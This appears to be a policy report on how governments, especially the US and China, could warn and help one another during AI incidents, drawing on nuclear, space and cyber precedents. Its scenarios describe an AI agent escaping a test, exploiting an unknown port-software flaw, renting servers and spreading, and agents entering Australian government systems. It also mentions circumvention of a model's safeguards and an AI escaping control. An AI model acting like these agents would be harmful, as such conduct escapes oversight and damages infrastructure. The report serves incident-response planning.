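| 0 | Sends the notice and keeps the developer's engineers on call | Confirms receipt and telephones the port operator | Does the port disconnect its scheduling server or look for proof first? |
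| 6 | Reports that the program has rented servers from a cloud company in Shanghai | Asks the company to find the accounts | Does China treat this as an accident or an attack? |
| 12 | Sends the code of a tool that removes the program | Tests the tool on an isolated computer | Does the company close the accounts or watch them for longer? |
| 24 | Finds that the program used an unknown flaw in port software, which American ports also use | Confirms the flaw from the port's logs | Do they tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying? |
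| 36 | Orders the developer to keep its logs of the test | Orders the port and the cloud company to keep theirs | Do they act before the cloud company's routine deletion at hour 48? |
| 48 | Publishes the basic facts | Publishes the same facts | How much do they say about the model? |
| 72 | Asks other developers to suspend similar tests for two weeks | Considers doing the same | Does either side halt if the other does not? |

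Suppose disconnecting the scheduling server costs the port $500,000 and would save it $3 million if the program is still running. By the inequality for warnings, the port should disconnect the server, even without proof, if it thinks the chance that the program is still running is above one in six.

Delay costs more once the program has spread to rented servers. Suppose it has infected 20 machines at hour 0, the number doubles every 12 hours until the cloud company closes the accounts, and each machine costs $10,000 to clean. If the company closes the accounts at hour 12, 40 machines are infected and the bill is $400,000. The bill rises to $1.6 million if it closes them at hour 36, and to $12.8 million at hour 72.

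Investigators may want to keep the accounts open to watch what the program does, but an extra day would cost $1.2 million. Copying the servers' memory before shutting them down might take an hour, during which the program would infect about two more machines. The two governments should therefore agree beforehand to copy the memory and then shut the servers down, because police officers and network engineers would otherwise argue about it while the program spread.

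Several of these steps depend on trust. The Americans send the tool's code along with the tool because Chinese engineers would be foolish to run a rival government's software without inspecting it. At hour 24, intelligence agencies on both sides might like to keep the software flaw secret, although that would leave their own ports open to the same attack. The request at hour 72 is the hardest to agree on. American developers may be the only ones running tests like the one that went wrong, so a halt of equal length could set them back considerably without affecting Chinese developers.

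### When one country is enough

One competent country can carry out some of these actions alone, while others fail if even one country does nothing. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts collective problems partly by how individual contributions combine.

With a *single best effort*, the most successful contribution determines the result. Barrett's example is deflecting an asteroid. Writing a patch for the port software is similar because one good patch can protect every port that installs it. A joint team of programmers may be slower than the software's maker. Governments need to agree only on who pays and how to distribute the patch.

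In a *weakest-link* problem, the least successful contribution determines the result. Smallpox could return from any country that still had it, and a program that copies itself can return from any country that leaves the servers running it switched on. Suppose nine countries each have a 99% chance of removing the program completely and a tenth has a 50% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is 46%. Raising the nine to 100% would increase this only to 50%, but helping the tenth reach 90% would increase it to 82%. Even selfish countries should therefore spend part of their budgets on helping the weakest one.

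In other cases the result depends on the *sum of efforts*, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Cleaning infected machines is an example if the machines attack targets everywhere. Each clean-up helps a little, but no country's contribution is essential, so each would prefer that the others do the work. Payments or agreed quotas can help, but they are hard to negotiate in a few days.

An incident can move from one type to another. In the port example, the developer could have ended the incident alone by stopping the agent before it installed anything. By hour 6, the cloud company in Shanghai also had to act, and after a week the outcome might have depended on every country with an infected server.

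### Asking for help in time: two Russian submarines

On 12 August 2000 two explosions sank the *Kursk*, a Russian nuclear submarine, in the Barents Sea with 118 men on board. Twenty-three of them survived the explosions and gathered in a rear compartment. Britain and Norway offered help, but Russia did not accept until 16 August, after its own rescue vehicles had repeatedly failed to attach to the escape hatch. Norwegian divers opened the hatch on 21 August and found the compartment flooded.

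The delay may not have changed the outcome. Russian investigators concluded that the survivors died within about eight hours, before any foreign team could have reached them. But nobody outside the submarine knew this while Russia was refusing help, so refusing was a bad decision even if it led to no deaths.

In 2003, NATO and other navies set up the International Submarine Escape and Rescue Liaison Office. It records which country has which rescue equipment and helps navies agree on compatible hatches and procedures. When a submarine is in trouble, the office coordinates offers of help, but it does not command a rescue fleet.

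On 4 August 2005 the AS-28, a small Russian submersible with seven men aboard, was caught in nets and cables about 190 metres down off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. This time Russia asked for foreign help within about a day. Britain flew in an unmanned vehicle that cut the cables, and the AS-28 surfaced on 7 August with all seven men alive.

Russia's early request for help probably saved the AS-28's crew, but it is harder to tell how much the submarine rescue office contributed, because other factors helped too. The AS-28 was intact and had air for several days, which gave help time to arrive, and Russian leaders remembered the public anger over the *Kursk*. Secrecy was a concern in both cases, and the cables that held the AS-28 reportedly belonged to a Russian underwater listening system. Russia could still admit a British team because the team needed access to only one spot for a few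 hours. An AI developer could similarly let outside engineers work on a single infected server while keeping them away from its models.

### What the nuclear convention settles beforehand

A country in an emergency has little time to negotiate who commands the foreign helpers or who pays them. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986; full text from the Centre for International Law), the companion to the 1986 notification treaty, settles most of these questions in advance.

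- **Request.** A member can ask any other member or the IAEA for help, even if the accident began elsewhere. It should say what it needs. If it can't, the two sides decide together.
- **Consent.** Helpers come only if the stricken country asks for them. A country that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.
- **Command.** The requesting country directs the overall operation on its territory. The helping country names someone to supervise its own people and equipment.
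- **Cost.** Helpers may work free of charge or ask for reimbursement. They should consider the needs of poorer countries and of those without nuclear facilities.
- **Immunity.** The requesting country may not arrest or prosecute the foreign team for what it does on duty. It also handles claims for damage that the team causes, except for wilful misconduct.

Members may opt out of the main immunities and the rules on claims. Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time, and both must protect confidential information they learn through it. Members also have a duty under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* to tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could send.

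Most of this could carry over to AI. Without immunity, an American engineer who deleted a program from a Chinese server might be prosecuted for damaging a computer. The rule on command would reassure the host that it could make the helpers leave. But the convention assumes that help must go to the place in trouble. In the port incident, the port is in China, while much of the information it needs is on a developer's computers in California. An AI version would therefore need a duty to answer technical questions from abroad by a deadline.

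### A nuclear satellite falls on Canada

Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. According to Canada's statement of claim, reproduced by the Japanese space agency, JAXA, in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite might come down there. The statement also records that the United States offered help within minutes and that Canada accepted at once.

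Later that day, the Soviet ambassador said that any contamination would be slight and offered to send specialists to help clean it up. Canadian officials replied that they urgently needed answers about the satellite and its reactor. The first substantial answers came after eight weeks and more detailed ones after four months. Meanwhile, Canadian searchers found radioactive debris across a large area, including some fragments with lethal levels of radiation.

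Canada was therefore right to want information more than Soviet experts. It already had an ally with suitable equipment, but only the Soviet Union could describe the reactor's design. The victim of an AI agent will often be in the same position. The victim can hire investigators anywhere, but only the developer knows what instructions the agent had and what else the agent did.

Compensation came slowly. A 1972 treaty makes a country liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. Canada spent almost C$14 million but claimed only about C$6 million. According to the legal study *After the Fall*, Canada left out what it would have paid for its staff and equipment anyway. It filed the claim in March 1979, but talks did not begin for almost a year. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly admitting liability.

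No comparable treaty covers damage by AI agents, so a victim would have a weaker claim than Canada did. But the settlement suggests that rivals can agree on payment without first agreeing on blame, and that the country that caused the damage can answer questions during the emergency without admitting that it owes anything.

### When governments respond separately

Governments have so far responded to AI incidents mostly on their own. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users made large numbers of sexualised fake images with it. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened separate investigations under their own online safety laws. X, the social network that offers Grok, limited image generation to paying users and later restricted edits that undressed real people.

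None of these governments needed another's consent, since each was regulating a service at home. Acting separately was also fast, and a joint decision would probably have taken longer than Indonesia's block. But blocking Grok in one country did not stop users elsewhere from making images of that country's citizens. Only xAI could stop them, and regulators might have persuaded it to act sooner by sharing their evidence and sending it one list of demands, even if each kept its own penalties.

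One government's decision can affect users in other countries, as the American restrictions on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers.

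The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on security standards for future models.

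A government that can switch off a model worldwide within hours has a powerful way to stop an incident. The order worked here because Anthropic had not published the model's weights and could cut off every user. A similar order could not recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The legal basis is also uncertain. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised questions about whether export controls can be used to regulate access to AI models.

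The suspension also took a defensive tool away from friendly countries. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, says many close allies already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the models came back in stages and that a group of organisations approved by the US government regained Mythos first. If allies had agreed on a list of essential users in advance, hospitals or power companies on it might have kept access throughout, unless they were the source of the danger.

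Foreign officials reacted cautiously. In *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry asks that trusted partners take part in such controls rather than have them imposed on them. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again. A duty to consult allies would have to allow for emergencies, perhaps by letting the United States act at once but requiring it to explain the danger to them within a day.

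### Agreeing to halt if a warning sign appears

A stronger joint response would be to pause development of certain AI systems. Few governments would accept a pause today, but they might promise to pause if a particular warning sign appeared.

In September 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. They called for national authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and for an international body to coordinate them. States would agree on minimum preparations, including registers of models and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger agreed action. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a stronger "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo audits, and an international network of AI security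 institutes could pause their work if it found the risk unacceptable.

Governments that disagree about the danger could still sign the same conditional promise to halt if a warning sign appears. Suppose a halt would cost each country $50 billion. A government that sees a 1% chance of the sign ever appearing expects the promise to cost only $500 million. One that sees a 20% chance expects it to cost $10 billion, but also thinks the world is much more likely to need the halt.

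A promise to stop that was easy to make could become very hard to keep once the sign appears. The sign will probably appear first in the most advanced project, just when its owners believe they are close to a decisive lead. Under the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a close and hostile rival would make stopping hardest at this point.

Laboratory experiments on climate change suggest that knowing precisely where the danger begins also matters. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied groups whose members could contribute money to avoid a catastrophe. If a group paid too little and crossed a dangerous threshold, all its members suffered a large loss.

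In a simple example with invented amounts, ten players can each give up to €20, and each loses €30 if the total falls short of a target. If they know the target is €100, they can agree to give €10 each. Once nine have paid, the tenth is better off giving €10 than losing €30. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as enough others do.

Now suppose the necessary total could be anywhere between €50 and €150, with every amount equally likely. Within this range, an extra euro lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €3 to the group but only 30 cents to the player who gives the euro. The group would do best to pay €150, yet each player does better by giving nothing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

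Barrett and Dannenberg's results fit this reasoning. Groups nearly always avoided the catastrophe when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes this research and adds that an uncertain threshold still leads to more cooperation than no threshold.

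Cooperation can survive a smaller amount of uncertainty. In the simple version, if the range runs from €85 to €115, an extra euro is worth exactly €1 to the player who gives it. If the range is narrower, the euro is worth more, so players will keep paying as long as the others do, but if it is wider, they will stop. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line of this kind and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

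These experiments are only modest evidence about states. The players risked small sums and answered to nobody, whereas governments face voters, companies and military advisers. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that cooperation in coordination games is especially likely when players can talk and observe each other, but AI rivals can observe little of each other's work. The leader in AI also expects to gain power by continuing, while a player who refused to contribute saved only a little money. All three differences make a halt harder to achieve than cooperation in the game. But only a handful of countries would have to halt, and they could threaten each other with sanctions over many years.

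A treaty can define its warning sign precisely, for example as a certain score on a test of whether a model can copy itself to new servers. This makes violations easier to identify, but nobody knows at what score the real danger begins, so a government that believes it can safely go a little further will still be tempted to do so. Research that narrows down where the danger begins would therefore help cooperation as well as safety.

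### What a halt technically requires

States that promise to stop a project also need a way to stop it and to show others that they have. Barnett and his co-authors, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined 35 measures that could help. They graded 15 as highly ready, meaning no technological hurdles remain, and 12 as needing significant work. The other eight lacked a working prototype or a clear definition.

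Authorities could already track new shipments of AI chips, inspect data centres, limit computing power and shut down chip factories, which satellites could confirm. Chips that reliably report their own location, and hardware or software that shows what a chip is computing, are much less developed. It is therefore easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is running only permitted work.

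States could halt AI work by switching off whole data centres. This would be simple to verify but would also stop hospitals, banks and ordinary users from running harmless programs there. Halting only one type of training would do less damage, but inspectors would need tools that do not yet exist. A halt may also have to cover the use of existing models if the dangerous model has already finished training. Even then, better algorithms could let developers do the same work later with less computing power.

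Barnett and colleagues conclude that every plan for a halt that they examined requires substantial control over computing power, and that most also depend on immature technology. They therefore recommend starting to track chips internationally soon. Their grades are preliminary estimates from 2025 and cover technological readiness, not political willingness. For example, they grade periodic inspections of data centres as highly ready, though no country competing in AI has offered to admit a rival's inspectors.

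### Secrecy, cheating and sabotage

Proof that a project has halted may help a rival, the same problem that makes arms inspections hard to accept. A government could also stop the project that inspectors know about and continue another in secret. The temptation to cheat grows with the length of the halt, because a government that keeps working gains that much time on its rivals. A brief halt of one kind of test, like the one at hour 72 in the port incident, is therefore easier to keep than an open-ended ban on training.

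A state that suspects cheating may decide to act alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make this the basis of stability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage such projects. This approach is attractive because sabotage needs no consent or inspectors, and fear of it might make a state more willing to prove that it had stopped.

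But sabotage resembles a single best effort in a dangerous way, because one state can decide to do it even if all the others think it a mistake. Suppose five states suspect a harmless project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to attack it. The chance that at least one attacks is 41%. The attack could destroy a system's safeguards along with its computers, or lead the victim to retaliate.

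The threat of sabotage would also damage the other joint actions. After a data centre failed, its owner would have to wonder whether a rival had caused the failure, and so would hesitate to accept the rival's repair tools or give the rival's engineers access to its logs. A rival that wanted to help would find it almost impossible to prove its good intentions unless someone both governments trusted could examine the evidence.

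## Which institutions are needed, and who should take part?

Before the American and Chinese engineers in the port incident could work together, news of it had to get from a developer in California to a duty officer in China. Getting the news through is harder when the victim is in a country with no AI incident channel.

### From an engineer to a foreign government

Suppose that late on a Friday an engineer at an American AI company sees that one of its agents has been sending commands to a power company in Brazil. Five things have to happen:

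1. The company reports the event to its own government, because the law requires it and the engineer knows whom to call.
2. An American agency judges the report. Its staff can tell from the agent's logs whether the power company is in danger, and can demand more logs if they need them.
3. The American focal point sends Brazil a notification.
4. A counterpart in Brazil reads it at once and knows whom to telephone at the power company.
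5. Afterwards, both sides review what happened and correct whatever went wrong.

If the company has no duty to report, its lawyers may spend two weeks deciding what to do while both governments know nothing. An agency that can't judge reports will either forward all of them, until Brazilian officials stop reading them, or hold them back until someone finds an expert. The expert who understands the danger has to search the internet for a Brazilian email address if there is no American focal point, and a notification that took minutes to send waits until Monday if there is no Brazilian one. The review comes too late to help the first victim, but the next warning will fail at the same point without it.

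Improving one step does little good while another is missing. A law that made American developers report within an hour would not help Brazil if the agency receiving the reports closed at weekends.

### How the nuclear emergency centre works

The IAEA opened its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna in 2005. A few officers are on call at all hours, including an emergency manager and specialists in radiation and reactors. In a serious accident, about 200 trained staff from the rest of the agency can join them in shifts. After the Fukushima accident the centre worked around the clock for almost eight weeks.

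Each country gives the centre two contacts: a warning point that answers at any hour, and a competent authority with the knowledge and power to act. The warning point can be a police or civil defence control room, because the person on duty only has to recognise an urgent message and alert the right official. A small country can therefore afford one. Governments post their notices on a secure website, which replaced two older ones in 2011.

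The centre also keeps a register in which about 40 countries have listed the help they can offer, either by sending teams or by giving support from home, such as laboratory analysis and medical advice. In 2011, a radiation accident at a sterilisation plant in Bulgaria injured five workers. Bulgaria asked for help through the IAEA, and a French hospital treated the workers. Japan, by contrast, got much of its foreign help after Fukushima directly from countries such as the United States. The register is probably most useful to countries with few specialists and no powerful ally.

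Exercises take place at three levels:

- Contact tests, several times a year, check whether warning points receive a message and reply in time.
- Partial exercises, also several times a year, practise one task, such as filling in a notice or answering a request for help.
- A full exercise, every three to five years, simulates a severe accident in a member state that has volunteered to host it. In June 2025, more than 75 countries took part in a 36-hour exercise based on an invented accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant.

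Contact tests cost the least and catch the most common faults, such as an old telephone number or a password that only one official knew. Larger exercises can reveal disagreements between experts. After the Fukushima accident, Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. Both governments had reasons, but the difference confused the public. In an exercise at Cernavodă, Romania practised coordinating protective measures with Bulgaria and Moldova.

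The centre also gets regular practice on real events. It learns of well over a hundred in most years, many of them minor, such as the loss of a radioactive source. The US and China had little such practice with their military hotline.

### What the cyber networks add

Computer emergency response teams, which deal with attacks on a country's or company's networks, cooperate through a looser arrangement, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). They founded it in 1990, after outbreaks of self-spreading programs in which teams in different places could not reach or recognise each other. It now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries, including government teams from the United States and China. Existing members must vouch for a new team before it can join.

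FIRST offers a list of people who know each other, annual meetings and shared conventions, but it does not run an emergency centre or oblige anyone to send a warning. One of its conventions, the Traffic Light Protocol, labels a message by how widely the recipient may share it, from nobody beyond the named individuals to anyone in the world. An AI notice could use the same labels. Most of the exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot count how many warnings have prevented harm.

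Politics can still disrupt a technical network. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls. The same could happen with AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main testing bodies, is on a US export blacklist, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that this would make it awkward for the academy to take part in talks. An incident agreement would need to explicitly exempt emergency messages from such restrictions.

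The United Nations opened a directory of cyber contact points in May 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. Each state can name a diplomat and a technical official, which helps when a message is both a technical warning and a statement about intent. UN staff send a test message about every six months. The directory is voluntary, and there is little public evidence that states have relied on it in a serious incident, but it includes many countries that no AI arrangement covers.

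### What exists for AI

The closest thing to an international technical body for AI is a network of AI security institutes that governments founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

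The network's members have tested models together, and in July 2025 they published a joint exercise on AI agents. A year later they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice in testing, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). These activities build a common vocabulary and personal contacts, both useful in an emergency. But the network does research, and China is not a member.

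The table compares what the three fields have.

| Function | Nuclear accidents | Cyber incidents | AI incidents, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts at any hour | A duty under the 1986 convention | Many national teams; UN directory | No common list |
| Central hub | IAEA emergency centre | None with an emergency role | None |
| Register of help | About 40 countries | Informal | None |
| Exercises | Three levels, from contact tests to a full simulation | Regional drills; UN test messages | Occasional AI scenarios in cyber drills |
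| Are the United States and China both members? | Yes | Yes, in FIRST | Not in the network of institutes |

### American and Chinese agencies

The Asia Society paper argues that bureaucracy in both countries will hold back the AI dialogue even if their leaders want it to succeed. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand the most advanced models have little authority and the agencies with authority know too little about models. A serious dialogue needs technical evaluation, national-security review, knowledge of industry, diplomacy and access to the top leaders, and neither country has a body that combines them.

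In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department has most of the government's experience of testing models. The centre has agreements with the leading developers but cannot compel them to do anything. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have more authority over security but less experience of how models behave. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has been testing Anthropic's models in secret since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological dangers.

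The US arrangement for testing AI models changed repeatedly during 2026. In April the White House removed the new head of the Commerce Department's testing centre after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June a presidential order set up a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine models up to 30 days before release. The order gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, while the centre's parent institute would only be consulted (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials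 would move to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force may settle who is in charge. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Under its charter, the force must review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. At its first meeting, the force created a committee on reporting and response (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). It is considering whether to make reports compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New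 Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due in early February 2027, 120 days after its creation.

The United States already has an office that could send the warnings. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has exchanged arms control notices with Moscow around the clock since 1988. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use it for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. Its staff are not AI experts, but they know how to deliver an official message and confirm that it arrived.

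China has written down more of its emergency procedures. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that require monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A general law on emergencies divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and the non-binding guidelines on generative AI follow the same four phases. The paper describes the preventive measures as underdeveloped and recommends that developers commit in advance to specific precautions to take when a model becomes dangerously capable.

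China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, helped to write the country's main framework for AI risks and already belongs to FIRST, so it would be a natural point of contact. But it can't speak for the whole government. The internet regulator registers public AI services, the ministries of public security and state security handle attacks, and the foreign ministry conducts talks but can't give the others orders. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes take for China's equivalent of CAISI, is a network of research institutions that doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do.

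The Asia Society paper's best evidence that this fragmentation matters is that the 2024 Geneva talks lacked technical staff and did not survive a change of president, but the paper concedes that mistrust is fundamental. The military hotline went unanswered even though it was clear who was responsible for it in each country. The nuclear convention includes governments whose nuclear agencies are also divided. Each government is asked to name a contact that can speak for all its agencies, but not to reorganize them. Washington and Beijing could do the same for AI long before they decide which agency should control the release of models.

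Xiao (2026), a Chinese scholar, proposes much the same beginning in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She suggests first naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, then developing them into a fuller crisis mechanism. She also sees a gap between expertise and authority, but places it mainly between governments and the companies and universities that know the technology. Xiao complains that Beijing has not published an agenda for the dialogue, which has let the United States shape much of it.

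### How many countries are ready

The most systematic count of national arrangements is in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which examined 24 countries. Seven had fairly stable arrangements for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and six had them for reporting incidents and near misses at home. By comparison, 16 had stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, and 14 for taking part in international forums and standards.

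The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from laws, official websites and other public records up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and graded each from S, the highest, to D. "Fairly stable" means a grade of S or A. For cross-border warning, a country gets an S if it has an information-sharing agreement on AI, has issued joint warnings or guidance and has taken part in a multinational exercise. It gets an A for the exercise and one of the other two, and a B for any one of the three. A country with none of them gets a C if its computer emergency team belongs to an international network, and otherwise a D.

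The researchers did not combine each country's grades into a single score, so the results show which arrangements are rare rather than which country is best prepared. The method probably understates readiness, because a secret arrangement between intelligence allies would count as a "no". It could also overstate readiness, since one exercise and one jointly signed guidance document are enough for an A.

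A warning between countries works only if both the sender and the receiver are prepared. If seven of the 24 countries are ready, only 21 of the 276 possible pairs (about 8%) have working arrangements at both ends. An eighth country would add seven more pairs, so each new member gives the next one more reason to join.

### Two powers, a small group or everyone

The case for starting with the United States and China is that an arrangement between them would cover most of the projects likely to cause a serious incident. The US has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. Two governments can also agree on a form quickly and keep its contents secret.

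A warning channel between only the United States and China would leave out countries like Australia, which develops no frontier models but had at least two government systems entered by American AI agents in 2026. Such a channel would not have warned Australia, and the United States would have had no reason to tell China about a weakness in an Australian health portal. Including Australia could also help developers, who can use logs from the affected systems to see what their agents did after leaving the test environment.

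Australia would do better in a small group of capable states. It belongs to the network of institutes, and it shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Such a group could exchange technical details that its members would not publish. But most of the countries where an agent might find a victim or rent a server would be outside the group. Brazil, China, India and Indonesia are not in the network.

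Groups of this kind can also become rival camps. According to Tanner and colleagues, 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, while 29 countries signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. If each camp kept its own list of emergency contacts, neither would know whom to warn in the other.

An arrangement open to all countries would reach every affected country and give smaller states a say. All 193 UN members had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. At a Brookings discussion afterwards, more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Many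 governments may therefore join a warning system only if it comes with training and equipment. The UN dialogue could not run such a system because its mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027.

China favours UN bodies and the organisation it is setting up in Shanghai. The chair's statement from China's AI conference in July called for early warning, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", according to the World Internet Conference. The United States is more wary of global bodies. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva to speak about adoption and growth, and on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews. Both countries should be able to accept a list of duty officers, because it would not involve governing anything.

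The risk of leaks is a stronger objection to wide membership than slowness. Bodies that include every country are slow to negotiate rules, but forwarding a message to 193 countries takes no longer than forwarding it to ten. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If every country had an independent 2% chance of leaking a sensitive notice, the chance of at least one leak would be 4% with two recipients, 18% with ten and 87% with 100.

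Governments can avoid much of this conflict by giving different members different information:

| Who takes part | What they receive | Australia's position |
|---|---|---|
| All states | A shared contact list, direct notice when they are affected, and general warnings | Hears from the US focal point as a victim |
| States with capable AI security institutes | Traces to look for, results of joint tests and offers of experts | Helps to analyse the incident |
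| The United States and China | Details of incidents between them, including statements about intent | Not included |

With such layers, smaller states may get only what the larger ones choose to give them. It would help to have a rule that a country that an incident has harmed, or is about to harm, receives everything it needs to protect itself, whichever layer it belongs to. Under this rule, Brazil would get the network addresses and file names for its power company even though it is not in the network of institutes.

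### The least costly package

A country needs hardly any new night staff if an existing 24-hour desk receives the notices and an AI specialist is on call at home. Most countries that would take part already have a cyber or civil defence desk that never closes. Australia's cyber security centre, for example, runs a 24-hour hotline. A separate duty desk looks like the most expensive part of the arrangement. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,600 of them, so keeping a single seat occupied at all times takes five or six people.

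The staff numbers below are rough estimates.

| Part | Staff | Law | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | Two officials | A duty on developers that covers internal tests and keeps reports confidential | Developers test the reporting line twice a year |
| Assessment | Eight to ten specialists in a country with frontier developers, two or three elsewhere | Power to demand logs within hours | Institutes judge the same invented incidents and compare their answers |
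| Focal point | An existing 24-hour desk and one coordinator | Permission to send a first notice without further approval | Unannounced contact test every three months |
| Shared contact list and register of help | Three to five people for all members | Agreed terms on costs and immunity for helpers | Members check their entries twice a year |
| Exercises | Two or three planners, lent by the host | None | A short exercise every year and a full one every three years |
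| Review | A temporary panel of three to five after a serious incident | Limits on using its findings to assign blame | A report within 90 days, without sensitive details |

A country like Australia would need about six permanent staff. At A$250,000 each, they would cost A$1.5 million a year. The United States would need 11 to 13, many of whom it already employs. The UN could host the list by adding an AI entry to its cyber directory, so governments would not need a new treaty or secretariat. The network of institutes could keep the register of experts, provided it let Chinese institutions list their own experts.

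The order in which a country sets up these institutions also matters. Australia can start with the focal point, because most of its warnings will come from abroad. The United States should start with developers' duty to report, because a focal point in Washington will have nothing to send until developers tell it what has happened. Either country can run the first contact test, a single telephone call at three in the morning, without waiting for the other.

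## Is limited cooperation enough?

A warning can prevent harm only if there is still time to act on it. Some critics of limited cooperation doubt there will be enough time, and think rivals need binding limits instead. Others see even a warning channel as a concession to an opponent.

### When there is no time to act

A warning can prevent harm only if

*d* + *n* + *r* < *T*.

Here *d* is the time the developer takes to discover the incident, *n* the time the notice takes to reach the victim, and *r* the time the victim needs to respond. *T* is the time from the start of the incident until the harm is done. Suppose a developer monitors its agents closely and discovers a break-in after one hour. If the developer and its government each take the 24 hours that the rule above would allow them, *n* is 48 hours. A victim that needs 12 hours to respond can prevent the harm only if it takes more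 than 61 hours to occur. If duty officers passed the notice on within a total of one hour, that threshold would fall to 14 hours.

A faster channel helps with some incidents much more than with others:

- An agent that stays in a network for days gives the victim time to remove it.
- An attack that is over in minutes leaves no time to warn the first victim, but others with the same weakness can still repair it.
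- Nobody can recall stolen model weights, but thieves need time to use them, and other countries can strengthen their defences meanwhile.
- If an AI system far more capable than people escaped control, nobody might be able to stop it by the time they noticed.

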